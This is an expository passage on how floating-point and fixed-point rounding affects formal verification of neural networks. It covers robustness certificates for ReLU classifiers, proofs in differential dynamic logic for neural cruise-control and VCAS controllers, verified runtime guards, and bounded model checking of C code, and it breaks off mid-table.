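Let ∘ stand for an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The standard model of rounding error is

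fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ u and |η| ≤ a,

provided the result does not overflow. Here u is the unit roundoff, and δ is the relative error. The term η covers products and quotients so small that they land among the subnormal numbers. Its limit a is 2⁻¹⁵⁰ in float32 and 2⁻²⁵ in float16. For additions and subtractions η is zero, because a sum that small is always exactly representable.

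Now take a dot product of length n, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Each product picks up one factor (1 + δ) from its own multiplication and another from every addition it passes through afterwards. Adding n terms takes n − 1 additions, so no product collects more than n factors. Multiplied together, n such factors lie between (1 − u)ⁿ and (1 + u)ⁿ, and their product differs from 1 by at most

γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

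Apart from the tiny absolute errors, the computed dot product therefore equals the exact dot product with each weight changed by some relative amount of at most γₙ.

Many textbooks replace γₙ with nu/(1 − nu), which is simpler to handle but requires nu < 1. Carson, Ma and Shao (2026), in *A framework for trackable and modular rounding error analysis*, point out that low-precision formats and large problems increasingly violate this condition. The form (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, which goes back to the numerical analyst James Wilkinson, does not require it. This form is awkward for calculations that involve division, but the layers of a ReLU network only multiply and add.

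An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a neuron in the first layer has n = 784. In float32, γₙ is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. In float16 it is 0.47, so the bound allows for every weight to be wrong by almost half its value. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, γₙ is 3.5 in float16, and the textbook formula for it gives a negative number. Actual rounding errors partly cancel and are usually much smaller, but a proof has to allow for the worst case.

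### Ruling out overflow

The error model says nothing about results that overflow, so a proof has to exclude overflow for every input in the ball, meaning the set of inputs within distance ε of x. Murray does this one layer at a time. For layer l he needs two numbers, both valid over the whole ball: r_l, a limit on the length of the exact activation vector (the layer's list of outputs), and D_l, a limit on the distance between the exact and the computed vectors. The first follows from the weights:

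r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε

r_l = ‖W_l‖ r_(l−1) + ‖b_l‖

where b_l is the vector of biases. The computed vector entering layer l is then no longer than r_(l−1) + D_(l−1). Multiplying this by the length of the longest row of weights gives S, a limit on the sum of the absolute products in any dot product of the layer. Multiplying it by the largest single weight gives M, a limit on any one product. The layer cannot overflow if M is below the format's largest finite value and

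S(1 + γₙ) + (absolute errors) + (largest bias) < largest finite value.

The overflow check uses the deviation bound, which is valid only without overflow. This is not circular, because the check at layer l uses only the bound for layer l − 1, and the input has no deviation, so D₀ = 0. The proof can therefore alternate between the check and the bound from the first layer to the last. If a check fails, the certifier issues no certificate, so the theorem does not have to assume that overflow never happens.

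### The deviation from layer to layer

A layer does two things to rounding error. It stretches the error it receives, and it adds some of its own. This gives the recurrence

D_l = α_l D_(l−1) + β_l

with coefficients

α_l = ‖W_l‖ + κ ‖abs(W_l)‖

β_l = κ ‖abs(W_l)‖ r_(l−1) + u ‖b_l‖ + (absolute errors).

The matrix abs(W) contains the absolute values of the weights, which are needed because rounding errors in positive and negative terms may not cancel even when the terms do. The factor κ equals (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, which is γₙ with one more rounding for adding the bias. In float32, α_l is only slightly larger than ‖W_l‖, and β_l is small compared with the activations.

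For the last layer, the error in the margin between two labels matters more than the distance between two whole vectors. Murray bounds that error with a similar formula, E = αD + β, where D is the deviation of the last hidden layer. The coefficient α starts from the length of the difference between the two labels' rows. The rounding terms use the sum of the two rows' absolute values instead, because the machine rounds the two scores separately.

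### The final condition

The certifier observes a margin at x, and this margin already contains rounding error. It needs a guarantee about the rounded margin at some other input x′ in the ball. The proof gets from one to the other through exact arithmetic. The exact margin at x is smaller than the observed one by at most E_centre. Moving from x to x′ costs at most L · ε, and this step is valid because it concerns exact margins only. Rounding at x′ costs at most E_ball, which is larger than E_centre because inputs in the ball can be longer than x. The new test is therefore

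observed margin at x − L · ε − E_centre − E_ball > 0

for every rival label. If it holds and the overflow checks pass, the deployed network gives every representable input in the ball the same label as x.

For the small network in float16, u = 2⁻¹¹ and n = 2, so κ = (1 + u)³ − 1 ≈ 0.001466. All four entries of abs(W₁) are 1, and its spectral norm is 2. There are no biases, and the absolute errors, around 10⁻⁷, are too small to matter here. For the false certificate at ε = 2.9995, the steps are:

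| Quantity | At the centre | Over the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Input length, r₀ | 5 | 7.9995 |
| Hidden activations, r₁ = √2 · r₀ | 7.071 | 11.313 |
| Hidden deviation, D₁ = 2κ · r₀ | 0.0147 | 0.0234 |
| Margin error, E = √2(1 + κ) · D₁ + √2κ · r₁ | 0.0354 | 0.0567 |

The observed margin is 6 and L · ε is 5.999, which leaves 0.001. The two error terms add up to 0.092, so the new test rejects the certificate. The test accepts radii up to about 2.954, which is somewhat cautious because float16 ties first occur at a distance of about 2.998. In float32 the error terms add up to 0.000011, so the test accepts a radius of 2.9995. This is correct because the float32 scores at (4, 2⁻¹⁰) are exact and do not tie.

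### How many certificates survive

Murray first ran the new certifier on the known counterexamples, and it rejected all of them. On the networks with huge biases, it certified nothing at the standard radii. He then ran it on the full test sets of six classifiers: the three image networks of Tobler and colleagues, two for handwritten characters (EMNIST, with 62 or 47 labels), and one for particle-physics measurements (HIGGS). The table gives the percentage of inputs that each version of the test certifies.

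| Classifier | Radius ε | Exact arithmetic | float32, worst-case bounds | float32, with float64 measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 labels | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 labels | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

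CIFAR-10 loses 27 percentage points, far more than any other dataset, because its inputs are long relative to the radius. Network size doesn't explain the loss, since the 62-label EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses just over one point. Rounding error grows with the numbers being rounded, while the allowance L · ε grows with the radius. A CIFAR-10 input is on average 207 times as long as its radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. On CIFAR-10 the average rounding allowance is slightly larger than the average L · ε.

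Much of this loss comes from a conservative bound on the float32 deviation, which a measurement can tighten. Before deployment, the developer can run the network in both float32 and float64 on the same input and compare the results at the last hidden layer. By the triangle inequality, the float32 result's deviation from the exact one is at most the distance between the two computed results plus the proved deviation bound for float64. The float64 bound is tiny, so this limit is almost entirely measured error.

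This works only at x, since nobody can measure every input in the ball. For the other inputs, the measurement can still help tighten the limits r_l, which multiply worst cases through the layers and usually far exceed the activations that occur. The certifier can replace these limits with the activation lengths measured in float64, plus the most that any input in the ball could add and the float64 run's own error. With both changes, the certifier recovers about half of the lost certificates on CIFAR-10 and about four-fifths on HIGGS.

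The test certifies the same inputs in float64 as in exact arithmetic, but it certifies none in float16. The float16 result is weak evidence about how float16 networks behave, because worst-case bounds over hundreds of terms are too loose to separate a safe network from an unsafe one. Still, the method is not yet useful for the short formats that specialised chips often use.

The certifier also has to compute spectral norms, and Murray applies the rounding theory to that computation too. He runs the matrix products of the Gram iteration in float64, bounds their error with the same dot-product formula, and adds that bound to the result so that it never falls below the true norm. For CIFAR-10 this takes 19.5 seconds, compared with 19 hours using exact fractions. Certifying one input then takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

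### The comparison with ERAN

ERAN is a collection of verifiers from ETH Zurich that includes GPUPoly, a tool for graphics processors. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) presents GPUPoly as sound for floating point under every rounding mode and order of execution. GPUPoly bounds each neuron by linear expressions in the neurons of earlier layers and evaluates these expressions using intervals rounded outwards. According to Murray, it is the only other public verifier that accounts for floating-point execution and handles networks of this size.

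GPUPoly's float32 mode also does its analysis in float32, and it verified almost nothing on four of the five image networks. For a fair comparison, Murray therefore kept GPUPoly's float64 analysis and changed only the allowance for the network's rounding, setting it to the float32 level for multiplications. This favours GPUPoly because it undercounts the float32 error in additions. The table gives the percentage of test images that each tool certifies and the network classifies correctly.

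| Classifier | Murray, exact | Murray, float32 with measurement | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 labels | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 labels | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

GPUPoly does better than Murray's method on CIFAR-10 in exact arithmetic, but it loses that advantage when rounding is included. This is because GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances grow as they pass through the layers. Murray's method instead subtracts a single total allowance for rounding from the margin.

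The two tools certify slightly different properties. GPUPoly limits the change in each pixel separately, and Murray chose the limit so that GPUPoly's region fits inside his own, which makes GPUPoly's task easier. However, all five networks were trained with a method designed to keep Lipschitz constants small. This favors a test based on those constants, so the gap between the exact columns might be different for ordinary networks. The drop from GPUPoly's exact column to its float32 column is better evidence because both columns come from the same tool.

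### Every order of addition

The γₙ bound holds for any order of summation, including left-to-right, any parallel scheme, and an order that changes from run to run. A sum of n terms takes n − 1 additions however the machine groups them, so no term can pass through more than n − 1 additions.

Because the general bound covers every order of addition, it is loose for some of them. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) contains a proof that when a machine adds numbers in pairs, then adds the pair sums in pairs, and so on, the number of roundings per term grows only with the logarithm of n. With 784 terms, each product goes through at most ten additions. Counting the multiplication, that is at most 11 roundings, while the general bound allows for 784, and the float16 factor falls from 0.47 to about 0.005. A developer who knows that the machine adds in this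 order could therefore certify much more.

Szász and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no method that is sound when the order of operations varies, despite explicit claims that ERAN is. Murray's test is such a method for fully connected ReLU networks in a fixed number format. Unlike interval bounds, a deviation bound limits the distance from the exact value. The exact value is the same for every order, so nobody has to find the worst order. The run that supplies the observed margin at x can use a different order from later runs, because the proof compares each run with the exact margin.

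For the sum that Szász and colleagues built from 512 ones, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴, the dot-product bound allows a deviation of about 1,028 from the exact value of 512, which covers the wrong answer of 0. A test with that allowance would not certify a network whose label depends on the sum. GPUPoly, by contrast, widens each product by one unit in its last place and does not separately allow for reordering the additions. If such an analysis adds the ones first, its interval stays within a few units of 512 and excludes 0, so the doubt about ERAN's claim seems justified.

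The certificate applies to only one number format, so a float32 certificate does not cover a float16 deployment. The machine-checked part of the proof also covers only dot products computed in sequence, because it builds on the library of verified error bounds that Kellison, Appel and colleagues (2023) present in *LAProof*. The extension to other orders relies on the counting argument, which is a standard textbook result but not part of the machine-checked proof.

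### What the proof covers and what it assumes

Murray checked every numbered result of his theory in the proof assistant Rocq, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. Apart from Rocq's standard axioms, the proof assumes only that the spectral norm exists and has nine familiar properties.

The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python, and no proof shows that they implement the theory correctly. In this respect it offers less assurance than the Dafny program, where the verified code is the code that runs. Murray checked that the exact-arithmetic part reproduces the verified certifier's outputs on the three image networks, and audited the rest by hand. The bugs in the 2021 certifier suggest that the missing proof is a real weakness, because they were also small mistakes in a program based on a sound theory. Murray lists generating a verified program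 from the Rocq proof as future work.

The theorem also assumes that the machine rounds each multiplication and each addition separately and to nearest. This excludes fused operations, which round only once. Kellison and colleagues have machine-checked error bounds for fused dot products, but Murray leaves fused operations and specialised chips to future work. The matrix units in AI chips can break the rounding model altogether. Activation functions must also be computed exactly. ReLU qualifies because it returns either its input or zero, but a function built from exponentials would add rounding errors that the theory does not include.

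Finally, the machine must keep subnormal numbers. TensorFlow, which these networks' training code uses, replaces them with zero in float32 and offers no supported way to turn this off. Murray therefore ran the networks in a plain single-threaded program and tested that its arithmetic matched the model. An appendix covers TensorFlow's behaviour by raising each operation's absolute error limit from 2⁻¹⁵⁰ to 2⁻¹²⁶. This makes almost no difference in float32, but that part of the proof has been done only on paper.

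## Cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance with rounded neural networks

A certificate like Murray's covers one output at a time, which is enough for a classifier that labels a single image. But a cruise control changes the car's speed, which changes its next input, and this loop repeats for the whole trip. Small errors can then add up, as they did in the Patriot's clock. For example, a robot that should stand still but creeps forward at one millimetre per second moves 3.6 metres in an hour.

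A bound on each output therefore does not limit the total error. One remedy is closed-loop reachability analysis, which takes a set of possible states and computes how the controller and the physics change it step by step, widening the set each time to account for rounding. This covers only a fixed length of time, often seconds, whereas a cruise control has to be safe on a trip of any length.

Another remedy is to use an invariant, a condition on the state that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves, even with the worst error possible in that cycle. The car with the rounded controller may end up far from where exact arithmetic would have taken it, but this is harmless as long as its actual state still satisfies the invariant.

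### Programs that include the physics

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a logic for proofs of this kind. Its programs combine ordinary computing steps with differential equations:

| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | Sets x to the value of e |
| x := \* | Sets x to any real number |
| ?Q | Continues only if Q is true |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | Lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time while Q stays true |
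| α ; β | Runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Runs either α or β |
| α\* | Repeats α any number of times |

The table is an operational semantics over the real numbers, since every variable holds an exact real value. The formula [α] Q means that Q is true after every possible run of α. A typical safety claim has the form

pre → [(ctl ; env)\*] post

where *ctl* is the controller, *env* is the physical environment, *pre* describes the starting conditions and *post* the safe states. The star puts no limit on the number of cycles, so a proof covers unlimited time. Researchers usually build such proofs in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL.

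A robot in a corridor, which Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, introduced as a test case, makes a small example. In a slightly modified version, the robot is at distance p from a wall and sets its speed v towards the wall at least once every T seconds:

ctl: v := \* ; ?(0 ≤ v ≤ Vmax and T · v ≤ p)

env: p′ = −v, for at most T seconds

The controller may pick any speed that passes the test. A program that permits a range of safe actions without choosing among them is called a control envelope. The invariant is p ≥ 0. The robot travels at most T · v before the next decision, and T · v is no more than p, so the robot cannot reach the far side of the wall.

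Dynamics are harder for cars and aircraft, but researchers have proved envelopes for several such systems. *CESAR* (2023) presents a method that finds envelopes automatically, for instance for a train that must brake before the end of its track.

### From an envelope to a neural network

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) transfers the safety proof of an envelope to a neural network. Its method, VerSAILLE, needs the envelope's invariant and a controller monitor, which is a formula that takes the current state and a proposed action and is true only if the envelope permits that action. An older technique called ModelPlex derives the monitor from the envelope. For the robot, the monitor is the test inside ctl, applied to the proposed speed.

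The network g then has to satisfy one condition:

for every state x in the invariant, the monitor accepts the action g(x) in state x.

This condition concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, like Property 3 of ACAS Xu, and contains no differential equation or time limit, so a network verifier can check it. If it holds, every run of the loop with the network is also a possible run of the loop with the envelope, so the envelope's proof covers that run.

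In the cruise-control example, a car approaches another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the distance between them, v the closing speed and B the maximum braking deceleration. The invariant is p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B), where v²/(2B) is the gap the car needs to brake to the speed of the car in front. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits other accelerations if the gap will still be large enough for braking at the next decision.

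Most network verifiers cannot handle the square in this condition directly because they accept only linear constraints. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer wrote a tool, N³V, that encloses each curve between straight lines, passes the resulting linear problems to an ordinary verifier, and checks any violation the verifier finds against the exact curve.

N³V showed that a cruise-control network with 256 neurons was unsafe. About 3% of its inputs led to unsafe actions, some of which ended in a crash. After two more rounds of training that often started from those inputs, the network was safe except at very small distances, where a backup emergency brake would have to take over. The check took about two minutes. Only one of the four closed-loop reachability tools tried on this problem proved any safety result. It took almost twelve minutes to prove safety for a tenth of a second, starting from 0.009%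 of the states.

They also analysed networks for VCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It aims to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The previous advisory determines which network is used next. Of the eight networks they analysed, only the two used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe when the intruder was in level flight. In one unsafe case, the network advised a descent after an advisory to climb, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. When the intruder was climbing or descending, even the two safe networks had violations.

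### Rounding as an opponent's move

All these proofs assume that the network computes exact real numbers and that the vehicle does exactly what the network commands. In the corridor example, a small deviation from either assumption can cause a collision. If the robot stands right at the wall (p = 0) and T is one second, the envelope permits only zero speed. If rounding or the motor adds 0.01 m/s, the robot is one centimetre into the wall a second later.

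Stopping earlier only postpones the collision. If the robot stops half a metre from the wall, the same error moves it to the wall in 50 seconds, and the robot cannot back up. So no controller that keeps to this envelope can be safe under such an error, even though the proof of the envelope is correct.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, look for control envelopes that remain safe despite errors. They note that earlier methods combining closed-loop analysis with rounding bounds covered only a limited time. In older work on controllers without neural networks, *Automated Formal Synthesis of Provably Safe Digital Controllers for Continuous Plants*, Abate, Bessa and colleagues account for finite-precision arithmetic when designing controllers for systems with linear dynamics.

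The 2025 method treats errors as moves in a game. Differential game logic extends dL with two players, Angel and Demon, and marks which of them makes each choice. In an ordinary safety proof Angel makes every choice, including the controller's, and the system must stay safe regardless. To define robustness, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert give the controller's choice to Demon, who tries to keep the system safe. One cycle of the game then goes as follows:

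1. Angel shifts the sensor reading within a fixed bound.
2. Demon picks an action that the envelope permits.
3. Angel changes that action by at most δ. The change can represent rounding, an inaccurate motor or both.
4. Angel decides how the environment behaves until the next cycle.

An envelope is robust if Demon can keep the system safe however long the game lasts. Even with all errors set to zero, a robust envelope must permit at least one action in every state that can occur. This requirement is useful because an envelope that permits no actions is vacuously safe, like the Ariane semantics with no rule for the failed conversion.

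If the robot can also reverse, its envelope is −Vmax ≤ v ≤ Vmax and T · v ≤ p. At the wall, with errors of up to 0.01 m/s, Demon can choose −0.01 m/s. The actual speed is then between −0.02 and 0 m/s, so after one second the robot is between zero and two centimetres from the wall. This envelope is robust against any speed error δ up to Vmax/2. If there is a second wall behind the robot, at distance W from the first, T · δ must also be at most W/2, because otherwise the corridor is too short for an error of that size.

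### Two conditions for one cycle

Proofs about such games can be arbitrarily hard, so Teuber, Lohar and Beckert derived conditions in ordinary real arithmetic, which an algorithm can always decide. The condition for a robust envelope is:

for every true state in the invariant and every sensor reading that the error permits, there is an action that the monitor accepts for that reading, such that the monitor also accepts, for the true state, every action that the output error can turn it into.

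The condition on the network drops "there is an action" and uses the action that the network computes:

for every true state in the invariant and every sensor reading that the error permits, the monitor accepts, for the true state, every action that the output error can turn the network's output into.

Both conditions concern a single cycle. The invariant extends them to unlimited time because it holds again for the true state at the end of each cycle, and the next cycle can start with the full error allowance. The proof therefore does not need to account for the total drift.

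The first condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it can fail at a state that satisfies the invariant but that the system never reaches. It is still worth checking first. Otherwise, if a proof for the network fails, the developer does not know whether the network or the envelope caused the failure.

A simple formula can stand in for the network to show how an error allowance arises. With T = 1 and p between 0 and 100, in metres and seconds, the robot drives towards the wall at speed

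v = M − 100/(p + 10).

With M = 10, the formula is safe in exact arithmetic, but it gives exactly zero at the wall, so it tolerates no error. With M = 9.5, the robot at the wall backs away at 0.5 m/s. If the sensor there reads 0.25 metres instead of zero, the formula gives 9.5 − 100/10.25, or about −0.256. If the output is also 0.25 m/s too high, the robot still backs away at about 0.006 m/s. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert proved that the formula with M = 9.5 remains safe for every distance in the range, with one wall or two, under errors of up to 0.25 in both the sensor and the output.

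### Finding a program within the bound

The safety proof now covers any program whose output stays within 0.25 of the formula. To find an efficient one, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert used fixed-point arithmetic and a tool called Daisy. When a program keeps k bits after the binary point and drops the rest, each rounded result loses at most 2⁻ᵏ. Daisy computes a worst-case bound on the error these losses cause in the output. This is a deviation bound, as in Murray's certifier, but here it is a target for designing the program.

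Daisy starts with few bits for every variable and adds bits to all of them until the bound meets the target. It then tries removing bits from groups of variables, keeps the reductions that still meet the target, and picks the version with the lowest estimated hardware cost. It outputs a C++ program, which the chip-design software Xilinx Vivado turns into a circuit for an FPGA, a chip whose logic developers can configure.

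A version of the robot formula with 32 bits throughout has an error of at most 5.37 × 10⁻⁶ and takes 68 clock cycles. The safety proof allows an error more than 46,000 times as large. Daisy used this allowance to produce a version with at most 17 bits per variable, which takes 30 cycles.

Daisy analyzes the fixed-point arithmetic without considering safety, and its analysis shares only the number δ with the safety proof. This separation lets each tool do what it is good at, but the combined method can reject a fixed-point program that is safe for reasons neither analysis captures.

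### What happened to the cruise control and the aircraft

The 2024 envelope for continuous cruise control, in which the network can choose any acceleration within a range, was not robust. It allowed the car to come so close that only full braking would prevent a crash, and it assumed that full braking had exactly the strength B. In the 2024 example, B is 100, so a car with a closing speed of 50 needs a distance of 12.5 to brake. If the car is barely further away than that and its brakes deliver only 99, it hits the car in front at a closing speed of about 5.

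Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the envelope so that it no longer depends on perfect full braking, and proved in KeYmaera X that the new version is safe and robust. They then verified the existing network against it with an allowance of 1.0 on the acceleration, which is 1% of full braking on the 2024 scale.

In the discrete version, the network scores three actions (full braking, no acceleration and full acceleration), and the car takes the one with the highest score. However small the rounding error, it changes the action for some inputs where the scores are nearly tied. An image classifier would fail a robustness test at these inputs, but for a controller the change is harmless if both actions are safe in that state. If each score may be off by up to 0.01, any action within 0.02 of the highest score might be chosen, so every such action has to be safe. A network that the researchers trained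 for this purpose met this requirement.

The two VCAS networks choose among advisories in the same way, and both remained safe under a small error without any change to their envelope.

| Controller | Verification, exact | Verification with error | Bits needed, same for all variables | Clock cycles, mixed bit widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 32 | 567 |
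| Cruise control, discrete | 59 s | 1 min | 32 | 579 |
| VCAS after "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 42 | 655 |
| VCAS after "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 42 | 656 |

The extra verification time is modest. Searching for a fixed-point program took between one and a half and two hours per network. Mixing bit widths helped much less than it did for the robot, saving 2% to 6% of the bits and at most 0.7% of the running time. On the continuous cruise control, for instance, Daisy could only reduce some variables from 32 bits to 31.

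A word length of 31 or 32 bits seems like a lot for keeping a network's error below 1.0. Some of the bits go to the integer part, which has to be large enough to prevent overflow. The rest are probably needed because the worst-case bounds are loose, as with Murray's float16 classifiers. Speed is not a concern, because 656 cycles take less than seven microseconds on a 100 MHz chip, and the cruise control in the 2024 example makes a decision every tenth of a second.

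The allowance of 1.0 also has to cover every source of error in the acceleration. Daisy's program may use all of it for rounding, which would leave nothing for inaccurate brakes. The method can handle sensor errors, but the cruise-control study assumes perfect sensors and a correct physical model, including a car in front that never changes speed. The trust boundary leaves out Daisy, the steps that unroll the network's loops before tuning and restore them afterwards, Vivado, and the chip.

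### Fixed point on different machines

Besides being efficient, fixed-point arithmetic produces the same bits on every processor with correct integer arithmetic, because summation order does not matter once an analysis has ruled out overflow. The code must still specify whether dropping digits from a negative number rounds it down or towards zero, since the results differ.

A guarantee for such a program should still hold on a different machine, as long as that machine is fast enough to make a decision every T seconds. This is inferred from the arithmetic rather than tested, since Teuber, Lohar and Beckert compiled their programs for only one kind of chip.

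Some controllers avoid numerical arithmetic altogether. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) takes learned controllers that can be represented exactly as Boolean circuits and repairs unsafe behaviour by patching the circuit. Such a circuit does no rounding, so it computes the same outputs on every machine that implements it correctly. However, the safety analysis only covers states reachable within a limited number of steps.

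*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives a theoretical reason not to verify the fixed-point network directly. For ordinary ReLU networks over the reals, verification is NP-complete, which roughly means that finding a violation can be hard but checking one is easy. The paper proves that for quantised networks, which compute with short integers or fixed-point numbers, verification is PSPACE-hard if the property can use operations on individual bits. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than any in NP.

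The hardness result does not settle how hard verification is for real controllers, because it needs numbers whose length in bits can grow exponentially with the size of the problem's description. At a fixed 32 bits, running the network is a quick way to check a claimed violation, so the problem is in NP. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) points out that for a logic of fixed-length bit strings with bitwise operations, satisfiability is only NP-complete, which suggests that the additional difficulty comes from the network's arithmetic.

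Verifiers for quantised networks are difficult to apply to cruise control because they work with strings of bits, while the braking condition is a polynomial in real distances and speeds. Proving safety for the real-valued network and adding a bound on the rounding error avoids this mismatch.

### A verified guard around an unverified network

N³V has handled networks with up to 270 neurons, and many controllers are larger. VeriPhy leaves the controller unverified and guards it with a small verified program, which performs these steps in each cycle:

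1. It asks the untrusted controller for an action.
2. It evaluates the monitor. If the monitor accepts the action, the program sends it to the motors, and otherwise it sends a safe fallback action. For the corridor robot, the fallback is to stop.
3. It reads the sensors.
4. It checks whether the new readings fit the physical model, and raises an alarm if they do not.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that a computer cannot run a ModelPlex monitor directly without error, because the monitor is a formula over the real numbers. Bohrer and colleagues therefore gave dL a second semantics, in which the program text stays the same but each variable holds an interval whose ends are 32-bit integers. A sum that overflows gets an infinite end instead of wrapping around. A formula can be true, false or unknown. For example, if x lies in [1, 2] and y in [0,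 1], the program evaluates "x < x + y" by comparing [1, 2] with [1, 3]. These intervals overlap, so the result is unknown. The guard treats an unknown result like a rejection and uses the fallback.

Bohrer and colleagues proved that any formula true in the interval semantics is also true over the reals. They implemented the guard in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, so their proofs extend from the physical model to the machine code for ARM and x64 processors. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert's proofs stop at the C++ program.

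On a real robot, the guard measured speed in millimetres per second, time in milliseconds and distance in micrometres. Multiplying speed by time in these units gives micrometres, so the integers need no rescaling. The top speed was 250 mm/s and the longest cycle 220 ms, so the robot could travel 55,000 micrometres, or 5.5 centimetres, before the next decision. The monitor permits driving only when the obstacle is at least that far away. When Bohrer and colleagues installed a faulty controller that jumped to full speed near an obstacle, the guard took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it.

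The monitor checks the command that the controller produced, including its rounding errors. Nobody has to bound those errors or know the summation order, and the controller can run on any chip with any library. Only the monitor, which is small, needs an exact semantics. This makes it much easier to get a guarantee for a large network on undocumented hardware.

However, the guarantee covers the guarded system, so a network that constantly triggers the fallback is safe but useless. The fallback must also be safe in every state that satisfies the invariant. An aircraft cannot use stopping as its fallback, as a slow robot can. If the sensor readings no longer fit the physical model, the guard can only raise an alarm and trigger the fallback, which may not help.

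Users also have to trust the sensor and motor drivers, the solver for real arithmetic, the cores of two proof assistants, and the memory separation between the guard and the untrusted controller. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a project page by Rose Bohrer, describes follow-up work that uses games to make verified execution more robust. A later project, *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), combines a dL proof with runtime checks for a controller from Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles.

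VeriPhy's robot can only drive forward, so its envelope has the weakness that Teuber, Lohar and Beckert later identified. The robot's fallback speed of zero is an exact integer, so rounding cannot affect it. But a motor that creeps forward on a command of zero would still push the robot into the wall, and the sensor check would not raise an alarm until the measured distance fell below zero. In the experiments, a safety margin of about three centimetres covered such errors.

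## Verifying the C code of a neural network

The methods described so far either prove a property of a real-valued network and add an allowance for rounding, or leave the network unverified and guard it. It is more direct to prove that the property holds for the C program that will run on the device. Software verifiers already do this for ordinary code. They represent every number by the bits that the machine stores, so the model includes rounding and overflow, and the proof needs no separate allowance for rounding.

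A C loop that adds products one after another also specifies the order of summation, which an ONNX file leaves open. A compiler may still change that order.

### From a program to a formula

SoftSign is an activation function that some networks use in place of costlier S-shaped functions:

softsign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

Over the real numbers it never decreases. To check whether this also holds in float32, a programmer can write a short C program that takes two arbitrary finite inputs with x₂ ≥ x₁ and asserts that softsign(x₂) ≥ softsign(x₁). A bounded model checker turns this program into a list of conditions:

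d₁ = fl(|x₁| + 1) and y₁ = fl(x₁ / d₁)

d₂ = fl(|x₂| + 1) and y₂ = fl(x₂ / d₂)

x₂ ≥ x₁ and y₂ < y₁

The last condition contradicts the assertion, so any solution is a counterexample. Bit-blasting replaces each symbol with 32 true-or-false variables, one per bit, and each rounded operation with a logic circuit on those bits. According to *An efficient constraint based framework for handling floating point SMT problems* (2020), bit-blasting was first used for floating-point operations in CBMC, a widely used verifier for C. A general-purpose program called a SAT solver then searches for values that satisfy the whole formula. If none exist, the assertion holds for every input.

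The method is "bounded" because the tool replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. If a loop could run longer than that and the tool finds no counterexample, the right verdict is "unknown", because the tool hasn't checked the longer runs, as *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024) explains. In a neural network, the layer sizes determine how often each loop runs, so the tool can unroll the loops completely and its verdict covers every run of the network.

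The result still depends on which properties the programmer asks the tool to check. Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *The C Bounded Model Checker*, run CBMC on a function that computes the absolute value of a 32-bit integer. The first run reports success only because the program contains no assertion to check. With overflow checks switched on, CBMC finds the input −2,147,483,648, whose absolute value is too large for that integer type. The formula CBMC generates for this check has 221 variables, and the solver took about four milliseconds.

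### A function that decreases only in float32

SoftSign fails its check. Manino and colleagues give the counterexample x₁ = 15 and x₂ = 15.00000286102294921875, which is three float32 steps higher. The failure comes from the addition in the denominator, because neighbouring float32 numbers are 2⁻²⁰ apart between 8 and 16 but 2⁻¹⁹ apart between 16 and 32, so adding 1 to a number just above 15 can lose the last bit.

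In the table, the last two columns give the change from softsign(15) = 0.9375, in units of 2⁻²⁴, the spacing of float32 numbers there.

| Input | Denominator after rounding | Exact change | float32 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 + 1 · 2⁻²⁰ | 16 | +0.06 | +1 |
| 15 + 2 · 2⁻²⁰ | 16 + 2 · 2⁻²⁰ | +0.13 | 0 |
| 15 + 3 · 2⁻²⁰ | 16 + 4 · 2⁻²⁰ | +0.19 | −1 |
| 15 + 4 · 2⁻²⁰ | 16 + 4 · 2⁻²⁰ | +0.25 | 0 |

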